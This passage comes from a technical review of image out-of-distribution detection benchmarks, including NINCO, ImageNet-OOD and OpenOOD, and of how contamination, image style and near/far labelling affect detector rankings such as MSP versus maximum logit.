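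EVA02-L may reject so many of these images because the known object is small, partly hidden or off to one side, whereas it is usually the main subject of an ImageNet photograph. Choosing the best of 21 detectors on the contaminated set also favours those that reject known objects. Or the detector may be responding to a difference in style between Places and ImageNet, regardless of what the pictures show. In that case the 9.2% on the cleaned images could overstate how well it detects novelty, because the truly novel images also come from Places and share its style. The published figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

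Contamination can also hide differences in difficulty between test sets. On the full SSB sets, the best FPR@95 for EVA02-L was 30.0% on the easy classes and 33.1% on the hard ones. On the cleaned samples, the rates were 7.3% and 24.0%. Vaze and colleagues' ranking by distance in the tree had picked out harder classes, but known objects in more than half of the SSB-easy images hid most of the difference. Across all eleven sets, cleaning lowered the average of the best results from 22.6% to 12.2%.

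### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They argue that software can't remove the images containing known objects, because a program that reliably found those objects in difficult images would already be the detector the benchmark is supposed to test.

The candidate classes included 37 from wildlife photographs on the iNaturalist website, as well as dishes, household objects, nursing-home equipment and a few scenes. Each candidate was checked against WordNet's definitions, species classifications and Wikipedia to make sure that it fitted none of the keywords of any known class. A single matching keyword was enough to exclude it. For example, ImageNet's orangutan class lists both the common name and the scientific name of the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan is excluded because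 it matches the common name. The northern elephant seal could count as novel because it lacks external ears and is therefore not a sea lion.

They then inspected every image themselves instead of hiring outside annotators. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, the screen showed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible or if they couldn't decide whether one was. They also removed images that did not show the new class at all, such as wildlife photographs of tracks or remains. Besides NINCO, they released the 2,715 images that remained after they cleaned the eleven older samples.

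### The limits of NINCO

Careful inspection removes known objects, but it doesn't make the 64 classes representative. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them to be varied and difficult, and the gap between two networks can depend heavily on that choice. With the Mahalanobis score, a vision transformer accepted 8% of long-tailed silverfish as known objects, while a ConvNeXt accepted 92%. For cupcakes, the vision transformer accepted 35% and the ConvNeXt 11%.

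The choice of classes seems to explain one of the changes in ranking on NINCO. With MSP as the detector, vision transformers pretrained on captioned images had the lowest average FPR@95 on the older test sets, but a ConvNeXt had the lowest on NINCO. Contamination is probably not the cause, because the best of those transformers still led narrowly on the cleaned samples of the older sets, 37.3% to 38.6%.

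The screened set could still contain objects that both the annotators and the transformer overlooked. It also lacks the borderline cases that a deployed system would have to handle, because screening removed every doubtful image. Most of the 64 classes appear in ImageNet-21K, so they may not be new to networks pretrained on that collection. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear sign that pretraining helped more with those classes than with the rest.

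Scores may also be wrong in the opposite direction. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another inspected set, did not go through the process that produced ImageNet-1K, so a difference in style may make scores too good.

### When a training class is labelled novel

A benchmark can have problems in the data used to fit the detector as well as in the test images. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports such a case in Tobacco, a collection of office documents sorted into types such as memos, forms and résumés. The detector switches off parts of a trained network, records how a document's features shift, and measures how far these shifts lie from those of the training documents. With memos as the novel class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

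The AUROC was low because memos were not novel. Someone designing a difficult test may label a class novel even though it closely resembles the known classes, but here the network had learned to classify memos, and the training memos had also helped define what the detector treated as normal. If memos had merely looked as familiar as the other documents, the AUROC would have been about 50%. It was lower because memos lay closer to the centre of the training data than held-out documents of the known types did.

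Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the network and fitted the detectors again. The figures are average AUROCs over five runs:

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shifts | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.4% | 92.4% |

An easier correction gave a similar result. It kept the original network but used advertisements, which were absent from the network's training data, as the novel class. This raised the first detector's AUROC to 93.6%. On the corrected test, the feature-shift detector no longer appeared to fail, but it did slightly worse than a plain Mahalanobis distance.

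Balachandran turned the case into a test for this kind of leak that requires no retraining of the network. The test compares the ordinary detectors with a simple linear classifier that is given each document's novelty label. If the network has already learned a class, the linear classifier separates it easily and scores close to 100%, but the ordinary detectors do poorly because the class is part of their normal data. The test flags a class when the linear classifier is nearly perfect and the best ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%. A class that is new but difficult usually doesn't produce this pattern. For a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the ordinary detectors scored between 51% and 60%, but the linear classifier reached only 88.2%.

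In trials with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings. These 52 settings share datasets and networks, so they are weaker evidence than independent ones would be.

A related index, by Ascarate and colleagues (2026), checks whether the supposedly novel class overlaps with the known classes in the network's features. When Balachandran tried it on the same 52 settings, it did no better than chance at distinguishing leaked settings from clean ones. A leaked class often forms a separate cluster with few neighbours from other classes, so there is no overlap to detect. However, the comparison favours the newer test, because the settings contained the fault it was designed to detect. The index may still be useful for classes that do overlap.

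Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of known and novel datasets and found no leak of this kind. The test raised one alarm, for CIFAR-100 as known and CIFAR-10 as novel, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of that pair. A hard but clean pair can therefore look like a leaked one, so a suspicious result calls for a second run with the class removed from the detector's fitting data. Such leaks are unlikely in standard pairs anyway, because their novel images come from a separate dataset. The audit also covers only the data used to fit the detector, so it does not check for known objects in the test images, such as the hay in Places.

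## ImageNet-OOD: new classes without a new image style

Even a test set with no known objects can make detectors look better than they are if its images come from a different source than the training data. A detector can then respond to the source instead of the new class, just as it could respond to resizing noise in the CIFAR tests. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes an ensemble of classifiers as a detector, includes this confound in its definition of far-OOD sets. It describes near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in class, and far-OOD sets as also having a significant covariate shift.

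In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the effect of new classes from that of a new image style. They assembled new classes whose photographs were collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K's, and compared them with known classes in a new style.

### Building ImageNet-OOD

The candidate classes came from ImageNet-21K, as in the SSB. To avoid the known objects that the NINCO audit found in such sets, Yang and colleagues set out to remove four groups of classes:

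| Classes to remove | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes and everything above or below them in WordNet | Frozen dessert | It includes ice cream, a known class |
| Everything below "organism" | Herbivore | It includes cattle, but WordNet does not link the two |
| Classes that a known class may already cover | Cat, if the only known classes are dog and vehicle | The classifier may have learned "animal" instead of "dog" |
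| Classes that people confuse with a known class | Viola | It looks like a violin |

For the third group, they took each known class and excluded everything in the broadest WordNet category that contained it but no other known class.

The last group required manual work. After the first two steps, 5,074 candidate classes remained, and checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken more than five million comparisons. The manual check therefore covered only "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include "coffee maker" and "oven". This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare.

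Classes in distant parts of the tree sometimes look alike, although the shortcut assumes they don't. For example, an aqualung is equipment and a scuba diver is a person, but photographs of either usually show a diver wearing an aqualung. To catch such cases, the researchers also inspected the 1,000 candidate images whose network features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K images. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to radar equipment.

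### Gains over the baseline mostly disappear

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides the scores described earlier, the detectors included Max-Cosine, ReAct, and ASH-B. Max-Cosine uses the angle between the features and each class's weights. The other two edit the features before scoring them; ReAct caps unusually large values, and ASH-B deletes small values and makes the rest equal.

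They compared results on ImageNet-OOD with results on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different photo collection. Few of its images contain known objects, so contamination is unlikely to explain a large difference. The figures are average AUROCs, with the difference from MSP in brackets:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% (+3.3) | 80.5% (+0.7) |
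| ViM | 88.9% (+4.3) | 79.8% (0.0) |
| ASH-B | 90.1% (+5.5) | 79.5% (−0.3) |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% (+1.2) | 80.7% (+0.9) |
| ReAct | 82.7% (−1.9) | 63.4% (−16.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% (−8.6) | 64.8% (−15.0) |

ASH-B has the largest lead over MSP on OpenImage-O but scores slightly below it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by as much as one point.

The two test sets also contain different classes, so the table alone can't show that image style produced the earlier gains. To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues examined the images on which a detector and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B flagged pictures of text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more images unlike ordinary ImageNet photographs than ImageNet-OOD did. This judgement is based on a dozen examples per set, but it is consistent with the results in the table.

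A second experiment controlled for how far images lie from the training data. It used ImageNet-R, which shows 200 known classes as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each, according to every image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K image. They measured distance with a separate network that had learned from other photographs without labels. For each set they then fitted a line,

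AUROC = α + β × distance.

A higher α means the detector flags images from that set more easily, after allowing for distance. For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0% to 87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5% to 77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct didn't overlap either, but those for MSP did. The three newer detectors therefore responded more strongly to a known class in a new style than to a new class at a similar distance. However, α describes the line at a distance of zero, so the difference in α equals the gap at realistic distances only if the two slopes are the same.

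### Known classes drawn as sketches

If a detector recognises new classes, it should score a sketch of a known object above a photograph of an unknown one. Yang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-R, with 50,000 sketches of the known classes (ImageNet-Sketch), and with corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs (ImageNet-C). In each case they treated the altered images as known and ImageNet-OOD as novel. The figures are again AUROC:

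| Detector | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| ASH-B | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| Maximum logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

All nine detectors scored below 50% on both renditions and sketches. With the nearest-neighbour score, a random sketch of a known object scored higher than a random photograph of a new one only 26% of the time. MSP came closest to 50%.

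Some of these low scores may be reasonable, since a network trained on photographs probably mislabels many sketches, and a user might want an alarm for those. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked only at images that the classifier had labelled correctly. They set each detector's threshold to flag 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly labelled known images it flagged as well:

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions |
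|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

MSP and maximum logit perform almost equally well on ordinary photographs, but on renditions maximum logit discards 59% of the correct answers and MSP discards 42%. A standard test contains no renditions, so it would not reveal this loss.

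A photograph of an ostrich shows the same sensitivity. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with nearly 100% confidence, and MSP and three newer detectors all scored it above 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the model gave the same label with 98% confidence, and MSP still scored the image above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. The energy score placed it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. One image can't establish how often this happens, but here the scores fell without a new class or a wrong label.

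### Networks that have learned nothing

Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no known classes, so they argue that AUROC should stay near 50% on any images. It did on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged heavily blurred photographs as novel, with AUROCs above 50%, and classified heavily noisy ones as known, with AUROCs below 50%. They also tended to classify the renditions in ImageNet-R as known. Two other untrained network designs gave similar results, except for ViM on one of them.

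A network with random weights still turns an image into numbers that depend on its contrast and fine detail, so blur can shift a score without any training. That doesn't prove that trained networks rely on the same cues. The argument is also weaker for detectors such as Mahalanobis distance, which compare new images with statistics from the training images even when the network is untrained. The near-chance result on ImageNet-OOD suggests that its new classes differ little from ImageNet-1K in such basic image properties.

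### Where maximum logit gets its gain

On ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit still beats MSP slightly. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the known images into those that the classifier labelled correctly and those that it got wrong:

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled known images from novel images | 86.9% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Mislabelled known images from novel images | 54.7% | 61.8% | 62.4% |
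| Correctly labelled from mislabelled known images | 86.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% |

If the classifier's accuracy is a, the overall AUROC is

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct, novel) + (1 − a) × AUROC(mislabelled, novel).

A standard ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of known images correctly. At that accuracy, switching from MSP to maximum logit changes the first term by 0.76 × (−0.6), or −0.5 points, and the second by 0.24 × 7.1, or +1.7 points. The net gain of about 1.2 points therefore comes entirely from known images that the classifier mislabels. Maximum logit ranks these images higher than MSP does, but ranks the novel images almost the same.

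This follows from the purpose of maximum logit, which is to avoid flagging known images that resemble several classes. The classifier is also more likely to mislabel those images. Maximum logit therefore helps someone collecting photographs of new species, who has no use for misidentified pictures of known ones, but it is worse for catching the classifier's mistakes because it flags fewer of them.

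### Detecting failures instead of new classes

Failure detection tests that second purpose. A detector should accept every input that the classifier labels correctly and flag the rest, including images from known classes that the classifier mislabels. On ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-OOD together, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.9% for MSP and 84.1% for maximum logit. MSP also scored highest on OpenImage-O and all three sets of altered images.

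MSP's lead over maximum logit depends on the mix of failures. For a network with 76% accuracy, about 73% of the failures in the ImageNet-OOD test are novel images and 27% are known images that the network misclassifies. MSP leads by 0.6 points on the novel images and 8.7 points on the misclassified ones, for a weighted average of 2.8 points. If only 1% of inputs were novel, nearly all failures would be misclassified known images, and the lead would grow to about 8.4 points. A test with many novel images therefore understates how much a user who rarely sees them would lose by switching to maximum logit.

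The overall lead of softmax scores that Jaeger and colleagues found does not extend to every kind of input. Their measure, AURC, is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all the shares of inputs that a detector might accept. Lower is better. These are their results for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
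| Unfamiliar subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |

Mahalanobis distance helped with both of these sets of new classes, but MSP did better when the label was still valid. For the new-class tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out images of known classes that the classifier had mislabelled, so that they wouldn't affect a detector's score.

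They also found that rounding can weaken the MSP baseline. A very confident classifier produces probabilities so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1, and the detector can no longer rank those images against each other. With the usual 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of the CIFAR-10 test images for the transformer. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong labels was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A paper that uses 32-bit softmax probabilities could therefore report a gain of several points over MSP that comes from the number format.

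### Later studies of failure detection

Newer experiments mostly show that MSP is hard to beat at finding a classifier's own mistakes. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 19 existing detectors on five networks, using corrupted photographs, renditions and naturally difficult photographs of known classes. On a vision transformer, MSP separated correct from wrong predictions with an average AUROC of 85.4%, against 80.2% for maximum logit, 77.4% for energy and 70.7% for ViM.

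Features can still add a little when a method combines them with MSP. Shin and Kim's own detector, CANARY, removes the main directions of variation from the features, measures the distance to training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with MSP. By a version of AURC that adjusts for the classifier's accuracy, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test set. But average AUROC rose by less than 0.1 points on the vision transformer and by 0.9 points on a network with a weaker MSP. The tests also contained no new classes, so they don't measure how well CANARY detects novelty.

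When a test combines misclassifications with new classes, the best-performing method depends on which novel images are used. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) used DeiT-B, a vision transformer, with ImageNet-1K as the known data. On the near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, MSP had the lowest AURC of any single score, at 24.1%. On the far-OOD sets, KL-Matching did better, with an AURC of 9.3% compared with 9.8% for MSP.

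They also tried using two scores at once, accepting an input only if it passed both an MSP threshold and another detector's threshold. Adding Mahalanobis distance lowered AURC from 24.1% to 22.6% on near-OOD and from 9.8% to 7.7% on far-OOD. These figures are optimistic because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images, so the combination can never do worse than MSP alone. In a separate trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds in advance with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, then tested them on handwritten digits. The F1 score, which balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of known images that the system correctly answers, was 24.4% for MSP alone and 26.0% with ReAct added, so a small benefit remained, at least in this case.

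*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) gives evidence against simply preferring MSP. It compared 22 scores, and softmax-based ones were best at detecting mistakes on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The test for new classes excluded mislabelled images of known classes, so those images could not give maximum logit the advantage they gave it on ImageNet-OOD. Energy and maximum logit were still best on the convolutional network when the novel images were close to the known ones. On the transformer, no single family of scores was best for those images.

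The two findings can both be right. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used small images and took all their novel images from other collections, including resized LSUN and iSUN. Energy and maximum logit may have been better there at recognising new classes or at responding to a change of source. ImageNet-OOD offers a way to distinguish these two possibilities for ImageNet classifiers, but not for the CIFAR classifiers in their study.

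### Objections to the test

Some researchers think a detector should also flag a change of style. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch covariate shift because it can make a network unreliable, and tests them on renditions and corrupted photographs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counts both kinds of image as OOD. But a user who gets the same alarm for a new hospital scanner and a new disease doesn't know how to respond, and the classifier had correctly labelled many of the renditions flagged in Yang and colleagues' test. Separate scores for new styles and new classes would serve both users who want style changes flagged and users who don't.

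MSP isn't the only reasonable choice for a detector that should tolerate a new style. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several methods that edit a network's features, and counted restyled images of known classes as known. Of these methods, ASH-S, a relative of ASH-B, performed best on ImageNet. In the ImageNet-OOD experiments, ASH-B came closest to MSP on renditions and sketches.

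ImageNet-OOD covers a narrower range of classes than its size suggests. Yang and colleagues describe removing everything below "organism", yet their published list still includes people, such as nurses and astronauts, and plants, such as mangoes and prickly pears. The dataset has no animals, so it never tests whether a detector can flag an unfamiliar one. That is one of the harder problems for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a hundred dog breeds alone, and it is the main problem for a wildlife app. The manual selection also removed the classes that people find hardest to tell apart. Both omissions may make the test easier than actual use.

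The 13 networks also limit the result, because all are convolutional and predate the large pretrained models now in common use. Even among networks of one design, the training method affects how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different methods and found that no detector was consistently best. Average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76.2%, then fell slightly for more accurate networks. A 0.7-point lead over MSP could easily grow, vanish or reverse with another training method.

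The new classes are hard to separate even with a vision transformer. Li and colleagues took features from two ResNets and two vision transformers and trained a linear classifier to tell known images from ImageNet-OOD images. The classifier couldn't separate them completely, even though it had seen examples of both groups, an advantage no real detector has. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the feature directions that best distinguished the novel images raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average across their tests. But on a vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist plants. Tuning a detector on ImageNet-OOD could therefore improve its score there and weaken it on other kinds of novelty.

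## OpenOOD: what the near and far labels measure

A detector's score can vary so much between sets of novel images that many researchers now test on several sets. A common choice is the OpenOOD suite, which sorts its novel sets into near-OOD and far-OOD and averages the scores in each group. The two labels mean different things for CIFAR and for ImageNet, and their meaning changed between the suite's two versions.

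### The suite and its scores

Zhang and colleagues released version 1.5 in 2023, with these main tests:

| Known data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist plants, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200, a test that needs less compute, uses 200 of the ImageNet classes as known and the same novel sets. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods. On CIFAR and ImageNet-200 they trained each network three times, and on ImageNet-1K they mostly used a single published ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC for seven detectors that need no retraining. ASH and ReAct edit the features before scoring, and GradNorm measures how strongly an image would push the network's weights to change.

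| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| GradNorm | 54.9% | 57.6% | 73.0% | 90.3% |

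ASH leads on both ImageNet groups but trails MSP by more than 12 points on both CIFAR-10 groups. GradNorm is slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10 but beats MSP by five points on ImageNet's far sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and suggest that inconsistent testing in earlier papers is part of the reason.

On ImageNet, newer detectors also look better on the far sets than on the near sets. The full results include 18 detectors besides MSP that work on the same trained ResNet-50. Fourteen of them beat MSP on the far sets, but only six beat it on the near sets. A paper that tested only on far sets could therefore have presented eight of these detectors as improvements, although they did worse than MSP, the 2016 baseline, on the near sets.

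### Two meanings of "near"

*OpenOOD* introduced the first version of the suite in 2022 and defined the near and far groups by the kind of shift. Near sets differed from the known data only in their classes, while far sets also had an obviously different style. For ImageNet, the near group consisted of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, Species and ImageNet-O, and the far group consisted of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers.

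Version 1.5 still defines near and far by image content for CIFAR. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet count as near CIFAR-10 because they also show objects, while the far sets show digits, textures or scenes. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say what is close in meaning to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they used detector performance instead, and called the hard sets near and the easy ones far. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O therefore moved from near to far, although their content had not changed.

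Changing the images labelled near-OOD can change how detectors rank. In the 2022 version of OpenOOD, the nearest-neighbour detector had the highest near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, 80.8%, against 69.3% for MSP. In version 1.5 it has 71.1%, five points below MSP, and ranks 15th of 19. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but their near-OOD scores come from different photographs. Changes to the code and settings may also account for part of the reversal.

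On CIFAR-100, where the labels still describe content, the far sets are harder than the near sets for at least seven detectors, including MSP and the energy score. MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

### What follows from sorting by difficulty

If detectors' scores decide which ImageNet sets count as near, near-OOD is harder than far-OOD by construction. The large gap between the groups does show that they differ in difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but it can't show that resembling known objects makes novel ones hard to detect.

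A set can be hard for other reasons. In the NINCO audit, 41.6% of the inspected SSB-hard images contained a known object. If these images scored like ordinary known ones, even a detector that recognised every new class could reach an AUROC of only

0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%.

The real limit is probably higher, since detectors tend to give such images lower scores than ordinary known images. NINCO has no comparable limit, because its builders inspected every image. The near-OOD average for ImageNet therefore combines a clean test with one where some of the counted errors come from mistakes in the benchmark.

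The circularity also affects research that uses the labels as evidence. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures curvature, or how sharply the training loss bends when the network's weights change. Its measure of average curvature on ImageNet is about 26,800 for known images, 46,500 for near-OOD and 61,300 for far-OOD. The paper concludes that curvature grows with the severity of the shift. But "far" on ImageNet means "easy for existing detectors", and most of those detectors use the same network outputs that shape the curvature, so some association between the labels and curvature was likely from the start.

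CIFAR-100 is a fairer check because its near and far sets are grouped by image content. The same measure is 10,600 for known images, about 25,400 for the near set and about 26,000 for the far set, so it separates known from novel images but barely separates near from far. The largest curvature in any one direction does rise clearly, from 317 for known images to 682 for near and 2,348 for far. The ImageNet finding may well be right, but the CIFAR-100 evidence for it is mixed.

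### Setting difficulty separately for each model

The difficulty of a dataset also depends on the model being tested. ImageNet-O consists of images that misled a ResNet-50 with MSP. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested 525 published classifiers on ImageNet-O, and the ResNet-50 did worse than all the others. The results therefore measured how far each model differed from the ResNet-50 used to select the images.

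Their alternative builds a separate test for each combination of classifier and detector. It starts with ImageNet-21K, removes the known classes and their relatives in WordNet, and keeps 200 images of each remaining class. The detector scores 150 of them, and the average,

s(class) = (1/150) Σ S(x),

is the class's severity. A high value means that the detector tends to mistake the class for something known. Galil and colleagues sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list, which gives a long series of overlapping groups. They then pick eleven groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10), and test on the 50 images per class that they had set aside. Level 5 is the group of median difficulty for that particular model.

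Suppose one network assigns high confidence to viceroy butterflies and radar dishes, and another to viceroys and fried eggs. In a shared test, either radar dishes or fried eggs would have to be labeled hard for every network. The 2023 framework instead tests each network on its own weak points.

Most novel classes appeared at every level of difficulty for at least one of the 525 models. A few were hard for nearly all of the models. One was the viceroy butterfly, which looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class. Every model labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

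The framework also showed gains that a single average would hide. Replacing MSP with ODIN improved the AUROC of one vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. On some other models, ODIN's benefit shrank or became a loss as difficulty rose. Maximum logit made most models worse but improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%.

The drawback is that each model is tested on a different set of inputs. A company that expects radar dishes needs to know how well each candidate model handles them, but a model's own level 5 may not contain any. Galil and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are still valid, which is reasonable if the question is how well a model performs on its typical or worst cases.

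Contamination is a bigger problem here than in an ordinary test. Galil and colleagues filtered by class, not by image, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known objects in 38.2% of their sample from this collection. A classifier is rightly confident about a known object, so a class whose pictures often contain one gets a high severity score, which moves it towards level 10. Detection at level 10 was close to chance for all models. Some of that failure is real, as the viceroy shows, but some probably occurs because the sorting procedure puts the most contaminated classes there.

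### Gains on near and far sets

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, most of the improvement on far sets had happened by 2023. The table adds two later methods, SCALE and ISH, to the AUROC figures from OpenOOD version 1.5. Both methods come from the same paper. SCALE rescales the features of a trained network, while ISH changes how the network is trained. AugMix trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each photograph.

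| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ASH on a network trained with AugMix | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| ISH | 84.0% | 96.8% |

The figures for SCALE and ISH come from two HyperAI leaderboard pages, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood* and *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood*. The pages don't name the test sets, but they list the accuracy of SCALE's classifier as 76.18%, the same as that of the ResNet-50 in version 1.5.

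ASH closed 71% of the gap between MSP and a perfect score on the far sets, but only 9% on the near sets. SCALE then closed 19% of the remaining gap on the far sets and 15% on the near sets. In points, the near sets gained more from ASH to SCALE (3.2 against 0.8), mainly because the far sets had little room left to improve. Zhang and colleagues observed that near-OOD progress is slower, which was correct for the methods they compared but describes the step from ASH to SCALE less well.

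Training also contributes much to the near-OOD gains. AugMix alone added 1.5 points to MSP, and ASH alone added 2.2, but together they added 6.1. That combination was already available in 2023, and it scores slightly higher than SCALE does on the ordinary network.

Newer papers often report the two groups in ways that make them hard to compare. Hassan and colleagues give the improvement of their 2026 method, DAVIS, as a percentage cut in FPR@95 relative to the best earlier method:

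| Network | Far sets | Near sets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Swin-B | 25.1% | 25.5% |

These are relative changes. On Swin-B, a vision transformer, the 25.1% cut on the far sets is a fall from 49.6% to 37.2%, or 12.4 points. The gap between near and far gains is wide on the ResNet-50 and absent on Swin-B, so slow near-OOD progress may partly reflect the network most papers test on.

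The set of datasets called "near-OOD" has changed again. Hassan and colleagues add ImageNet-O to SSB-hard and NINCO, and so does *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). The latter's method trains on artificial images close to the known classes, but its main test uses iNaturalist, SUN, Places365 and Textures, none of which is in version 1.5's near group.

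An average over the near and far sets can hide a loss on one group. On ImageNet, ViM is 3.9 points worse than MSP on the near sets and 7.5 points better on the far ones. ViM leads by 1.8 points if the two groups are weighted equally, and by 2.9 if the five sets are, because three of the five are far sets. Adding another far set would increase the lead again. *Exploiting Local Flatness* reports a 1.63% improvement in average AUROC, which could come from similar gains on all sets or, as with ViM, from gains on some that outweigh losses on others.

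### Does one ranking predict another?

Galil and colleagues held the detector fixed and found that much the same classifiers performed best across difficulty levels, with ViT-L/32-384 first at every level. Someone choosing between networks can therefore learn a good deal from a few test sets, but choosing between detectors is harder.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on 16 pairs of known and novel datasets, using the same network design and training procedure throughout. The known dataset in each pair was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The table gives the number of pairs on which one detector had a higher AUROC than another.

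| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |

No detector won every time, as the title suggests. With all the training data, though, the results were far from random, and Mahalanobis distance was usually a good choice. The detectors' ranking varied much more when the network was trained on only a tenth of the data. Mahalanobis distance did worse in that setting, which the paper attributes to the many images needed to estimate its covariance matrix well. The dataset pairs are also less varied than their number implies, because they reuse a few collections and include the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN files, which contain artificial noise.

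Two synthetic datasets in the same paper show why no detector could be best on every dataset. In one, the novel points lie far from all known points and far from the boundary between the known classes. The classifier is very confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest known point gives 100%. In the other, the novel points lie close to the boundary, and a few stray known points lie close to them. Here MSP scores 100% and distance scores 32.5%. Which detector does better depends on where the novel inputs fall, and that can't be determined from the known data.

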